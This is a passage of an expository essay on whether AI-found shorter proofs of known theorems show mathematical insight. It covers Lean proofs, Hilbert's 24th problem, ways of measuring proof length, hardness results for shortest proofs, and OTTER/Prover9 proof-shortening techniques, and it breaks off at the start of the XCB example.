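# Shorter proofs of known theorems as evidence of machine mathematical insight

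## Proofs a computer can check, and Hilbert's question about the simplest one

For decades researchers have used computers to look for shorter proofs of known theorems, at first with programs built for logical deduction and more recently with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. The original aim was to find better proofs. Lately researchers have also used the search to test the machine, since a model that can improve on every proof people have written down may have understood something about the theorem. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what counts as a proof and how its length is measured.

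Mathematicians write journal proofs in prose for one another, leaving out steps they expect a trained reader to fill in. A formal proof gives all its steps in a fixed logical language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check them all. The proof assistant that matters most here is Lean; others include Rocq, Isabelle and Mizar. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly as a programming language treats "whole number" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. According to Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a proof assistant helps a person construct such an object and then verifies that it has the right type.

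### A small theorem in Lean

Suppose that two statements, A and B, are both true. Then "A and B and A" is true as well. Nobody needs a computer for this, but the example shows all the parts at work. It follows one in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of an online textbook, with the names changed:

```
theorem small (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hA
  apply And.intro
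  exact hB
  exact hA
```

The first line states the theorem. A and B are propositions, hA and hB are the assumptions that they hold, and the claim to prove comes after the last single colon. The next five lines are tactics, commands that each build part of the proof. The rule And.intro combines proofs of two statements into a proof that both hold. Applying it splits the goal into A and "B and A". The assumption hA proves the first. A second use of And.intro splits the remaining goal into B and A, which the last two lines prove.

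A more practised user would write less:

```
  apply And.intro hA
  exact And.intro hB hA
```

From either script Lean constructs a proof term, the complete derivation that the tactics only describe. The term that Lean prints for this theorem, again with the names changed, is

```
fun A B hA hB => ⟨hA, ⟨hB, hA⟩⟩
```

The proof term is a function that takes two statements, A and B, with a proof of each, and returns a pair whose first part proves A and whose second part is a pair proving B and A. Both scripts yield this term, so cutting the script from five tactics to two did not change the underlying proof. A short script can also produce a long term, because some tactics launch an automatic procedure, and one word in the script may then stand for a long stretch of derivation.

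Lean's kernel checks proof terms. Tactics, which produce these terms, can be complicated and have bugs, but the kernel checks their output, and independently written checkers can check it again. According to Lean's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst a faulty tactic can cause is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof". The same page says there is no technical reason to prefer one proof term to another. Any proof of a theorem is enough for the system, so the wish for a better one comes from people.

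Most Lean proofs begin by importing mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers and researchers have been building since 2017. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) put it at 1.9 million lines and describe the code review that every contribution must pass. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced on the community's forum that it had reached two million lines on 28 October 2025. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions, 770 contributors and 60 reviewers as of August 2026. A proof can cite any mathlib theorem in one line, however long that theorem's own proof is, so a "short" Lean proof is short only relative to the large body of work already in the library. Mathlib also comes with programs called linters that flag faults in a file. Baanen and colleagues mention some that flag variables and tactics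 that do nothing, and deleting these shortens a proof without any mathematical thought.

An older family of programs finds proofs without a human author. A resolution prover, such as William McCune's Otter, rewrites the axioms and the denial of the theorem in a simple form called clauses, then combines clauses under fixed rules until it reaches a contradiction. From "P or Q" and "not P, or R", it can derive "Q or R". The contradiction shows that the denial was false, and the chain of clauses leading to it is a formal proof, though of a much plainer kind than Lean's. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) describes the first proofs these searches find as "far from optimal by any measure of simplicity". Simplifying such proofs became a line of work in itself. Wos (2002), in *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning*, lists it among Otter's applications and connects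 it with a problem that David Hilbert had written down about a century earlier.

### The problem Hilbert left out

Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, had time to present ten unsolved problems in his talk at the 1900 International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The printed version has twenty-three, and mathematicians spent much of the following century working through them. The third of Hilbert's notebooks, now in the university library in Göttingen, contains an entry about a twenty-fourth problem.

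The German historian Rüdiger Thiele found the entry in Hilbert's notebook. *What is Hilbert's 24th Problem?* (Kahle and Oitavem, 2018) dates the discovery to 2000, but *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2002), which Thiele wrote with Larry Wos, dates it to the mid-1990s. Thiele told the story at length in a later article, also titled *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2003). Hilbert had not mentioned the problem in the lecture or in print, or even to Adolf Hurwitz and Hermann Minkowski, the two friends who proofread the printed version. The notebook has no dates, but entries a few pages later belong to 1901, so Hilbert probably wrote this one the year after the Paris lecture, looking back at a problem he had already dropped.

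The entry is a single hasty paragraph, barely legible in one place. In it Hilbert asked for "criteria of simplicity", in Thiele's translation, or a proof that certain proofs are as simple as they can be. He also wanted a general theory of the methods of proof in mathematics, and asserted that under given conditions there can be only one simplest proof. He wrote that anyone with two proofs of a theorem should keep going until each has been reduced to the other, or until it is clear how their assumptions and tools differ.

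Hilbert then suggested how to judge simplicity. His early work had dealt with invariants, algebraic expressions that keep their value under a change of coordinates, and with the relations among them, called syzygies. Knowing a syzygy can make it much easier to prove an identity. More generally, Hilbert wrote, each act of addition applies a law such as the commutative law, and such acts correspond to geometric theorems or logical inferences, so one can count them. Hilbert thought one could very well decide by counting which proof of the theorem of Pythagoras is the simplest.

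Thiele recounts that in 1888 the French mathematician Émile Lemoine reduced every ruler-and-compass construction to five basic operations, such as placing an end of the compass at a given point. Lemoine measured a construction's simplicity by the number of operations it used. Thiele thinks Hilbert probably had something similar in mind for proofs in general.

Thiele doubts that Hilbert dropped the question mainly for lack of time, and suspects that the theory of proofs was still too unformed for him to state it well. *Double-Negation Elimination in Some Propositional Logics* guesses, similarly, that "simpler" was too hard to define precisely. Kahle and Oitavem reply, in effect, that no evidence of Hilbert's motives survives and that any answer is speculation. They seem right, though the guesses do fit what happened afterwards. In a 1917 lecture in Zurich, Hilbert again included a criterion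 for the simplicity of proofs in a list of hard questions about the foundations of mathematics, and again supplied none. The school that grew up around him didn't supply one either. The nearest thing to come out of Göttingen was Saunders Mac Lane's 1934 doctoral thesis on abbreviated proofs in logic, which dealt with brevity rather than simplicity.

Bodner (2025), in *Hilbert's problems, Kant, and decidability*, calls counting steps a rudimentary criterion and points out its limits. It offers no obvious way to compare a proof in coordinate geometry with a proof of the same theorem straight from the axioms, since the two consist of different kinds of step. It also can't rank two proofs that have the same number of steps but use different operations, or the same operations in a different order. The count would work in general only if every proof broke down into the same small stock of basic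 operations. Bodner speculates that Hilbert hoped to find such a stock. In another notebook entry, Hilbert sketched a "theory of calculation" and asked how many elementary operations it takes to reach a given decimal place of π, but he never developed the theory.

Formal languages have since dealt with part of this problem. Logical calculi were still taking shape when Hilbert wrote the entry, as Kahle and Oitavem point out. A modern system fixes its rules in advance, and a program can count how often a proof uses them (though even within one system there is more than one thing to count). But that count may not measure simplicity. Kahle and Oitavem return to Hilbert's own example, the theorem of Pythagoras. A well-known collection has more than 350 proofs of it, and they find it more than doubtful that anyone would want to pick the shortest as the simplest. Thiele treats length as one of several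 factors, along with the reader's familiarity with the concepts and the novelty of the ideas. A count of steps doesn't reflect how much simpler a proof is to a reader who already knows the relevant theory.

*Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) objects that most of the literature reads Hilbert's problem too narrowly, as a request for a measure of simplicity. It uses his passage about two proofs of one theorem to ask when two proofs are essentially the same, and suggests identifying a proof with what remains after its redundant steps are removed. Kahle and Oitavem think Hilbert never asked about sameness itself. Whoever is right about Hilbert, the suggestion implies that a person or program that only deletes redundant steps has shortened the proof but not found a new one.

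### Recall and understanding

Language models now write formal proofs in bulk. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics to compare them with mathlib. Rothgang's list of notable AI formalizations includes the odd order theorem, a landmark in the theory of finite groups, and the Green–Tao theorem, which states that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of any length. The kernel checks such proofs without any information about where they came from, and any proof it accepts is correct.

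That gap is the evaluation problem. Both theorems have had published proofs for years, and the odd order theorem has had a formal one, in a different proof assistant, since 2012. A model trained on much of the world's mathematical writing may well have seen these arguments and may reproduce them by memorization, which means recalling training data instead of working out the answer. Putting a remembered argument into Lean still takes skill, but a different skill from seeing why the theorem is true. A correct proof of a known theorem is therefore little evidence of understanding. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026), which develops measures of the difference between formal proofs, notes that hardly anyone measures whether a generated proof was recalled.

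LeanEval, a set of hard formalization problems that Rothgang describes, does not publish the solutions that people submit. This helps a little, because it should keep those solutions out of the training data of later models. But mathematicians have already solved the problems, and the original proofs are in the journals.

One could instead test models on open problems, which have no published proof to recall. Models have begun to make progress on these. Aryal, for example, opens with AI's "seeming resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But open problems are awkward as a regular test, because each can be used only once, nobody knows beforehand how hard it is or whether the statement is true, and a failure is almost impossible to interpret.

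Asking for shorter proofs seems to avoid both difficulties. The model is given a theorem that already has a formal proof, the baseline proof, and asked for a shorter valid one. The theorem is certainly true. The kernel checks the new proof and a program measures its length, so mathematicians don't have to judge it. If the proof is shorter than any on record, it seems the model could not have recalled it, at least not whole.

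A shorter proof does not always show insight, and length alone cannot distinguish the proofs that do. The three lines saved in the Lean example show none. Hilbert's work on invariants also shortened proofs, but it did so by placing invariants in a broader framework. Thiele describes earlier papers in that field as masses of endless computation, whereas Hilbert proved the theorems in a few pages with almost no calculation. The test may also resist memorization less well than it seems to, because "shorter than any proof on record" is a claim about everything a model might have read, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

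## How the length of a proof is measured

In a passage quoted in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), the logician Gottlob Frege warned in 1893 that the length of a proof "ought not to be measured by the yard". He explained that a writer can make a proof look short by skipping links in the chain of inference. Readers who only want to be persuaded won't mind, but those who want to see why each step is evident need all the links on the page. Formal proofs contain all the steps, but people don't always measure the text that contains them. A resolution prover prints its inferences, while a Lean user types tactics and the inferences end up in a proof term that hardly anyone reads. Researchers therefore count several things, and a person or program can lower each count without improving the argument.

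### Steps, depth and weight

Research on resolution provers mostly measures proof length by counting inference steps. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* gives the figures that Prover9, the successor to Otter, reports for a theorem in algebra. The length is the number of primary inferences, which in this problem each substitute one side of an equation into another formula. Prover9 also simplifies formulas by rewriting them with equations it already has, but by default it doesn't count these rewrites. Replacing primary inferences with rewrites therefore reduces the reported length.

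A step count treats all steps alike, however complicated their formulas. Clause weight accounts for that complexity by counting the symbols in a clause, excluding parentheses, so (x * y) * z = x * (y * z) weighs 11. But anyone can reduce the weight without changing the reasoning by giving a long expression a name.

Depth, which Prover9 reports as the level, is the length of the longest chain of inferences from a starting clause to the contradiction. It doesn't count steps off that chain, so it can fall without any improvement in the mathematics. Suppose a proof has to join eight equations, a = b, b = c and so on, into a single one. Joining them from left to right takes seven steps, each of which depends on the one before. Joining them in pairs, then joining the results in pairs until one equation is left, also takes seven steps, but the longest chain has only three.

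These measures can rank the same two proofs differently. One Prover9 proof of the algebra theorem has 192 steps, and another has 195. The longer proof is shallower, with a level of 29 rather than 33, and its heaviest clause has a weight of 34 rather than 41. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* treats the choice of measure as dependent on context and suggests that simplicity may be a balance among several measures.

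Logicians often use the total number of symbols instead, which reflects both the number of steps and the size of each formula. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, calls this the most important measure. He also describes measuring a proof by the smallest blackboard on which one could present it, if each lemma has to stay up until its last use. This blackboard may be small even when the proof has many steps.

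### Lines, characters and tokens

The length of a Lean proof is easiest to measure from the text of its script. Lines are the crudest unit, since a user can put several tactics on one line. Counting characters avoids this problem but rewards one-letter names. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to shorten Lean proofs, counts tokens instead. The count leaves out the theorem's statement, comments and line breaks, and treats each name, bracket or operator as one token, however long the name. By this count, the proof that the AI system Seed-Prover wrote for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 36,478 tokens. It fills 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart.

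None of these units reflects how much work a tactic does. A small theorem from Aryal, with the names changed, shows the effect. If x is at most y, and y is at most z, then x is at most z + 1:

```
theorem loose_bound (x y z : Nat) (hx : x ≤ y) (hy : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hx hy
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hz
```

The first tactic derives x ≤ z from the two assumptions. The second applies the fact that anything at most z is also at most z + 1. Since the proof uses hz only once, a user can drop the name and nest one lemma inside the other:

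```
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hx hy)
```

Or the user can call omega, an automatic procedure for this kind of arithmetic:

```
  omega
```

The table counts the text after "by", using the token rules of Gu and colleagues. The character counts include spaces within a line but not indentation.

| Proof | Lines | Characters | Tokens | Lemmas named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two explicit steps | 2 | 63 | 13 | 2 |
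| The same steps, nested | 1 | 44 | 7 | 2 |
| omega | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The omega proof is by far the shortest of the three by every measure of text, but it has the longest proof term. The nested version yields a term with two lemma applications, which are the two ideas a person would mention. Omega assumes that the conclusion is false, turns this assumption and the two hypotheses into inequalities between integers, and combines them until they contradict each other. It then writes all of this into the term as a certificate that Lean's kernel can check. The certificate is longer than two lemma applications, but its exact size depends on the version of omega and can't be read off the script. The omega script is also the only one of the three that doesn't show why the theorem holds.

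### Proof terms

The term contains the steps that the script leaves out, so measuring it would seem to answer Frege, but there are two ways to count its size. One treats the term as a tree and counts a part every time it occurs, and the other counts each distinct part once. Suppose a proof starts from one axiom and has twenty more lines, each using the line before it twice. It has 21 lines as a list but 2,097,151 as a tree, because the tree spells out a line's derivation again each time the line is used. Pudlak notes that this simple way of turning a list into a tree makes a proof exponentially larger, although in the standard textbook calculus a cleverer conversion avoids the exponential growth.

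The gap is large in real libraries too. Aryal measured mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E8, an 8-by-8 table of integers, has determinant 1. The proof term has 561,653 nodes when counted as a tree but only 8,156 distinct parts, because a tactic produced the same pieces repeatedly. This 69-fold difference has no bearing on how good the argument is.

Term size also depends heavily on the choice of tools. Aryal found that certificates from automatic tactics make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs, compared with 9% in mathlib, and that this is the main reason OpenAI's proofs are longer. A user can shrink a term by switching to a tactic that produces smaller certificates, or shrink it much further by using a proof by computation. For example, a term proving 2 + 2 = 4 need only state that both sides are the same number, because the kernel does the addition when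 it checks the proof. With larger numbers, the term can stay small while the kernel does much more work, so even the term doesn't always contain the whole calculation.

### Checking time

The remaining measure is the work the computer does. Seconds vary from machine to machine, so Lean also has a unit called the heartbeat. Lean's reference manual defines the heartbeat count as the number of small memory allocations in a thread, which is meant to vary less across hardware than time does. According to Lean's documentation, users see the count in thousands. In a forum thread that Kudryashov (2025) started, Kevin Buzzard posted counts for three one-word proofs of 2 + 2 = 4. The tactic rfl, which checks that both sides compute to the same thing, took 71 heartbeats. Two general-purpose search tactics, tauto and aesop, took 81 and 108.

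Heartbeats can distinguish proofs with the same token count and show when a shorter proof just leaves more of the work to the computer. One theorem in the experiments of Gu and colleagues states that two numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 add up to at least 72. The original proof tried each value of the first number up to 71, and a quick call to omega ruled out 69 of the 71 cases. The shortened proof omitted that call and searched all the pairs, which raised the checking time from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds. Another proof shrank from more than seventy lines to five tokens, and its checking time rose from 0.9 to 10.8 seconds. But a shorter proof can also be faster to check. For a third theorem, the model replaced a long case analysis with one call to omega, and the checking time fell from 2.5 to 0.5 seconds.

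Heartbeats have their own weaknesses. They include the effort that tactics spend searching for a proof, so a user can run a search once, paste in what it found and get a lower count from a longer text with the same argument. Code that allocates little memory hardly registers. The counter itself can also go wrong. Kudryashov saw no change in the count after replacing a call to aesop with an explicit term, and suspected that the reason was Lean's recent move to processing theorems in separate threads. (Gu and colleagues switch that feature off when they count.)

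### What the library supplies

Every measure of a Lean proof except checking time treats a citation as nearly free: Nat.le_trans costs one token and one node of the term. Suppose that a contributor adds the little theorem above to mathlib under the name le_step. From then on anyone can prove it with

```
  exact le_step hx hy
```

which has four tokens instead of seven. The argument hasn't changed at all, only moved into another file. The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever mathlib absorbs the preliminary results of some field, and a proof written last year may be longer than this year's just because its author had to start further back. In the extreme case the library already contains the theorem, and the best "shortening" is to find its name.

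Library growth can increase the number of heartbeats a proof uses. Mathlib's documentation advises authors not to set a proof's heartbeat limit too tightly, because other people's unrelated changes will push the proof over it. One reason is that a tactic that searches the library's simplification rules has more to search as rules are added.

One could instead count everything back to the axioms, but then the library's share would far outweigh the new proof's. The practical answer is to fix one version of Lean and mathlib and compile every proof against it. When Aryal did this, however, 11% of the theorems in one set of AI-written solutions to Putnam competition problems stopped compiling, as did 67% of those in a set for the Mathematical Olympiad. Longer proofs are more likely to break, so the average length of the proofs that still compile is too low.

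### Why the shortest proof is usually unknown

Once the measure and the library are fixed, a machine can in principle find out how far a proof is from the shortest possible. There are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols, and the machine can check whether each one proves the theorem. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

In a letter dated 20 March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) considers a machine that decides, for any formula and any n, whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the largest number of steps that the machine needs for any formula, for a given n. Gödel stated that φ(n) is at least k·n for some constant k, and asked how close to this the best machine could come. If φ(n) grew only like k·n, or even k·n², machines could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.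 Mathematicians would choose an n so large that further thought would be pointless if the machine found no proof. Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible.

Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says that the letter came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. The problem is whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, where "easy" means in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's lower bound and showed that the bounded proof question is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which has only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. A fast method for an NP-complete question would give fast methods for all questions whose answers are easy to check. In the 2021 talk, Buss argues against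 Gödel's optimism on the grounds that mathematics is hard for people and machines even when they work together, and that some of the difficulty lies in bounded proof questions with n of moderate size. The argument is based on experience of mathematics, not on a theorem.

Counting lines instead of symbols can make it harder to determine whether a formula has a proof within a given length. A line can hold a formula of any length, so a limit on the number of lines still allows infinitely many candidate proofs. Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, showed that for the sequent calculus, a standard logical system, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

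Even a nearly shortest proof is hard to find in general. Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues (2000) showed in *Minimum Propositional Proof Length is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the shortest propositional proof, or even within a factor that grows like a power of log n. The result covers resolution and the usual textbook systems, whether one counts symbols or steps. It also holds when the algorithm is given a proof to shorten, which is the task here.

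Their argument for resolution starts from a different problem, which is to find the smallest number of inputs that must be switched on to turn on the output of a circuit made of "and" and "or" gates. Finding even an approximate answer was already known to be NP-hard. Alekhnovich and colleagues turn the circuit into a set of clauses that describe its gates and specify that the output is off. They then put a chain of m small implications in front of each input, so that a proof needs m steps before it can use that input. If m is large, these chains make up nearly all of the proof's length, so the shortest proof is the one that uses the fewest inputs. Anyone who could find nearly shortest proofs could therefore approximately solve the circuit problem.

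*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) later greatly strengthened the result for resolution. For a formula of size r and any positive ε, it is NP-hard to approximate the length of the shortest refutation even within a factor of 2^(r^(1/2−ε)).

All of this concerns the worst case. For a particular small theorem, an exhaustive search may well determine whether a shorter proof exists. But for a theorem of real interest, logicians have few tools for ruling out every shorter proof. Pudlak says they can prove such bounds only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. The known proofs of the four-colour theorem are very long, but Pudlak thought logicians were very far from showing that it has no short proof from the usual axioms of set theory.

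### Stronger axioms

The shortest length also depends on the axioms. First-order arithmetic makes statements about numbers, second-order arithmetic also makes statements about sets of numbers, and so on. By Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936, some theorems that can be proved at one level have much shorter proofs at the next. No computable function, however fast it grows, bounds the length of the shortest lower-level proof in terms of the length of the higher-level one.

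The effect of the proof system on length is easiest to see when length is counted in symbols. For a system T, one can construct a sentence that states, in effect, "this sentence has no proof of fewer than n symbols in T". If T is consistent, the sentence is true, because T could verify any such short proof and would then prove both the sentence and its negation. T can prove the sentence by checking every shorter candidate, but that proof is very long. A stronger system that can prove T consistent can prove the sentence in a few lines.

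Gödel counted steps, and this argument isn't enough for that measure. He never published a proof. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for arithmetic with addition and multiplication as function symbols. It shows a stronger result, that there is an infinite family of theorems that can all be proved in at most some fixed number of steps at the higher level, while no fixed number is enough for all of them at the lower level. A proof can therefore be shorter because it uses stronger axioms, so a fair comparison has to fix the axioms along with the library.

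### Scoring against a baseline

Ken and Dick (2022), in *Hilbert's Lost Problem*, propose scoring a proof by dividing its length by the length of the definitions in the theorem's statement, which doesn't require knowing the shortest proof. The ratio is huge for the four-colour theorem, which is easy to state and hard to prove. The ratio helps compare different theorems, but it ranks two proofs of the same theorem just as their lengths do, because both lengths are divided by the same number.

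In practice, therefore, researchers score a new proof by the fraction of a baseline proof's length that it saves. Gu and colleagues do this, taking the best of several attempts. The score depends on how short the baseline already is. For the small theorem above, the nested version saves 46% against the 13-token script, but a model that produced it would save nothing if the baseline were already the nested version.

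## How resolution provers find shorter proofs

A baseline proof may be long only because nobody has searched for a shorter one, and the first proof a resolution prover finds is usually poor. Researchers have greatly shortened such proofs by rerunning the same program with different instructions. Much of this work is in one small area of logic, where a proof applies a single rule repeatedly and its length is the number of applications. Logicians had already shortened each other's proofs in this area by hand, so the provers' results can be compared with theirs.

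### Condensed detachment

Detachment, or modus ponens, is the rule that concludes B from "A implies B" and A. Axiom systems for propositional logic normally have a second rule, substitution, which can replace a variable with any formula. Substitution is awkward for a program because there are infinitely many formulas to choose from. In the 1950s the logician Carew Meredith merged the two rules into condensed detachment, which removes the choice.

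The rule takes a major premise A → B and a minor premise C. As *Double-Negation Elimination in Some Propositional Logics* defines it, one first renames variables so that the premises share none, then finds the most general substitution that makes A and C identical, meaning one that changes no more than the match requires. The conclusion is B with that substitution applied. If no substitution makes A and C identical, the rule yields no conclusion.

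The standard example derives p → p from two axioms. Both belong to the Metamath library, a large public collection of formal proofs that Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, uses as a benchmark:

```
Axiom 1:  x → (y → x)
Axiom 2:  (x → (y → z)) → ((x → y) → (x → z))
```

Two detachments are enough:

```
Step 1.  Major premise:  axiom 2
         Minor premise:  axiom 1, renamed u → (v → u)
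         Match x → (y → z) with u → (v → u):  x = u, y = v, z = u
         Conclusion:     (u → v) → (u → u)

Step 2.  Major premise:  step 1
         Minor premise:  axiom 1, renamed p → (q → p)
         Match u → v with p → (q → p):  u = p, v = q → p
         Conclusion:     p → p
```

Meredith's notation records only the structure of a proof. If D(a, b) stands for a detachment with major premise a and minor premise b, the whole proof is D(D(2,1),1), and a reader can work out the formulas from that. With a separate substitution rule, the prover has to choose a formula such as q → p, whereas here matching the premises determines it.

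Two steps is also the minimum, because the axioms allow only four single detachments, D(1,1), D(1,2), D(2,1) and D(2,2), and none of them proves p → p. As theorems get harder, it soon becomes impractical to establish the minimum. Wernhard and Bibel (2023), in *Investigations into Proof Structures*, mention a prover that found proofs of guaranteed minimal length for only 86 of 196 benchmark problems in condensed detachment.

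### The given-clause loop

A prover has to find those two steps among everything else that follows from the axioms. McCune (2003), in *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual*, describes the loop that does this. The program keeps a list of clauses waiting for their turn and a list of usable clauses, which have had it. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the "best" waiting clause, which becomes the given clause, and move it to the usable list.
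2. Make every inference that has the given clause as one parent and usable clauses as the others.
3. Simplify each new clause. Discard it if it is too heavy or if an existing clause already covers it, and otherwise add it to the waiting list.
4. Stop if a clause contradicts another, since that completes a proof, or if no clauses are waiting.

Suppose that "best" means lightest, with ties going to the oldest clause, and that the program starts with the two axioms waiting and the denial of p → p set aside. Axiom 1 has five symbols, not counting parentheses, so it goes first. Detaching it from itself gives x → (y → (z → y)), which has seven. Axiom 2 has thirteen, so the program first takes the seven-symbol clause, then a nine-symbol clause made by putting one more variable in front, then an eleven-symbol clause made the same way. The next clause in this useless series also has thirteen symbols,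 so the program chooses axiom 2, which is older. With axiom 1 it yields (x → y) → (x → x). This becomes the sixth given clause, and the next detachment yields x → x, which contradicts the denial. The printed proof has two steps, because the program omits every clause that didn't contribute.

The proof is short here because the theorem is tiny. In general, nothing in the loop favours short proofs. The program picks clauses by weight or age, and neither is a good predictor of how many steps a proof will need. By default, Prover9 picks the oldest clause once and then up to eight light ones, a ratio McCune chose by experiment. The program reports the first proof it completes.

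The rule for discarding covered clauses can also make proofs longer. If the program derives a clause in thirty steps and later derives it again in five, it discards the second derivation as a duplicate, so every later step that needs the clause relies on the thirty-step derivation. Modern solvers for propositional logic don't guarantee proofs close to the shortest either, as Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues note in *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability*.

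### Searching again with a proof in hand

Larry Wos and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois spent much of the 1990s working out how to make OTTER search for shorter proofs. Their most direct method, ancestor subsumption, changes how OTTER handles duplicate clauses. The program keeps the copy with fewer ancestors, so a five-step derivation would replace a thirty-step one. This slows the program sharply in many cases. It also compares derivations of only one clause at a time, and combining the shortest derivations of each part may not produce the shortest proof. If a theorem consists of two claims, a long proof of the second that reuses steps from the first may add fewer steps to the total than a short independent proof.

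Wos exploited this with a technique called cramming. The researcher takes the longest part of a known proof and has OTTER reuse as many of its steps as possible in the other parts. In one case Wos describes, the total number of steps fell even though a 35-step proof of one axiom had replaced a 10-step proof.

Other methods change which clauses the loop picks. Robert Veroff's hints are clauses that the user considers promising, usually steps from an earlier proof. If OTTER derives a clause that matches a hint, it treats that clause as very light and soon selects it. OTTER can't use a hint as a premise, so a bad hint wastes time but can't make a proof wrong. Resonators, which Wos introduced, work similarly but ignore which variable is which, so x → (y → x) and x → (y → z) count as the same pattern, and resonators match many more clauses than hints do.

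The remaining methods restrict which clauses the program can keep. A weight limit makes it delete any new clause with more than a set number of symbols. Blocking is more selective. The researcher picks one step of a known proof and has OTTER rewrite that clause to "junk" whenever it appears, so that any new proof must avoid it. A companion program can block the steps of a proof one after another. Both methods shorten proofs only indirectly, by ruling out the proof that the last search found. The new proof is sometimes shorter.

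Wos reports that OTTER first derived the usual group laws from Kenneth Kunen's short axiom for groups in 98 steps, more than fifty of which involved rewriting, and eventually in 43 steps with no rewriting. OTTER also found a 200-step proof for a 23-letter axiom that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had announced in the 1930s, apparently without ever publishing a proof. For this first proof, Wos had supplied 68 of Łukasiewicz's theorems as resonators and forbidden any formula containing a double negation, partly because that restriction had worked before and partly out of curiosity. Shortening the proof to 50 steps took more than a year of intermittent work.

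### Proof sketches

Veroff developed hints into a method for finding new proofs. Suppose a theorem is hard to prove for distributive lattices but easy for Boolean algebras, which satisfy extra laws. The user first has the prover do the easy case, then supplies the steps of that proof as hints for the hard one. Some of those steps depend on the extra laws. If such a step still holds without them, the prover has to derive it another way. If it doesn't, the prover has to find a proof that avoids it. The old proof serves as a sketch, and filling each gap is a smaller problem than proving the theorem from scratch.

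A sketch can also carry much of a human argument into a machine proof. Beeson and Wos (2016), in *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry*, obtained OTTER proofs of 212 theorems about the foundations of geometry. Of the 29 theorems whose proofs took more than 40 steps, OTTER proved four without using a textbook proof. For the other 25, Beeson and Wos had to consult the textbook proof at the outset. Any judgment of what a prover has achieved depends heavily on whether its hints came from its own earlier output or from a person's proof.

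### The loop theorem

To shorten a proof, the prover uses its last proof of the same theorem as the sketch. Michael Kinyon's *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* demonstrates this with the algebra theorem behind the Prover9 figures in the previous section. The theorem states that every diassociative A-loop is Moufang. A loop resembles a group, but its multiplication need not be associative. A loop is diassociative if any two of its elements generate a group, and it is an A-loop if certain maps built from its multiplication all preserve that multiplication. The Moufang law is a weak form of associativity. Kinyon and two coauthors had first proved the theorem with OTTER's help.

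A prover that gets the steps of its own proof as hints usually doesn't find the same proof again, because the hints change the order in which the loop selects clauses, and a small change early on changes the rest of the search. Kinyon calls a proof stable if the prover does find it again. In his experience, first proofs are very unstable.

In each run below, the hints are the steps of the proof from the run before. The level is the proof's depth.

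| What Kinyon changed | Weight limit | Steps | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, nearly default settings | default | 470 | 43 |
| Added hints | default | 265 | 42 |
| Updated the hints | default | 236 | 39 |
| Set a weight limit | 48 | 192 | 33 |
| Tightened the limit | 40 | 216 | 35 |
| Tightened the limit | 38 | 205 | 33 |
| Tightened the limit | 33 | 195 | 29 |
| Tightened the limit | 30 | 183 | 30 |
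| Continued down to the lowest workable limit, then kept rerunning | 24 | 150 | 40 |
| Selected hints by age for one run, then reverted | 24 | 150 | 29 |

The first set of hints removed 205 steps, more than all the later changes in the top half of the table, and reduced the number of given clauses the prover needed from 935 to 169. The next update removed 29 steps but left the heaviest clause at 49 symbols. Kinyon then set the limit at 48 to exclude that clause, and the prover found a proof without it that was 44 steps shorter.

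Tightening the limit to 40 lengthened the proof to 216 steps. Kinyon continued from the longer proof anyway, since he had saved the 192-step one, and needed three more runs to get below 192. The length rose and fell again before reaching 150. With a limit below 24, the prover ran out of clauses without finding a proof.

Kinyon chose the limits, decided to accept a worse proof for a while and noticed when the reruns had stopped helping. None of this required him to look at the algebra, and the search supplied all the steps. He carried out the runs by hand to explain the method, and says that a program could easily do the whole process. Some of the reduction in length may be only apparent, because Prover9 doesn't count rewrites.

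### XCB

In a harder case the researchers contributed much more. The equivalential calculus is a logic whose only connective is "is equivalent to", written ≡ here. Its theorems are exactly the formulas in which every variable occurs an even number of times. Detachment takes A ≡ B and A and concludes B. A single axiom is one formula from which all the theorems follow, and the shortest possible ones have eleven symbols. By the end of the 1970s researchers had studied all 630 candidates of that length and settled most of them. Argonne researchers later settled all the rest except XCB:

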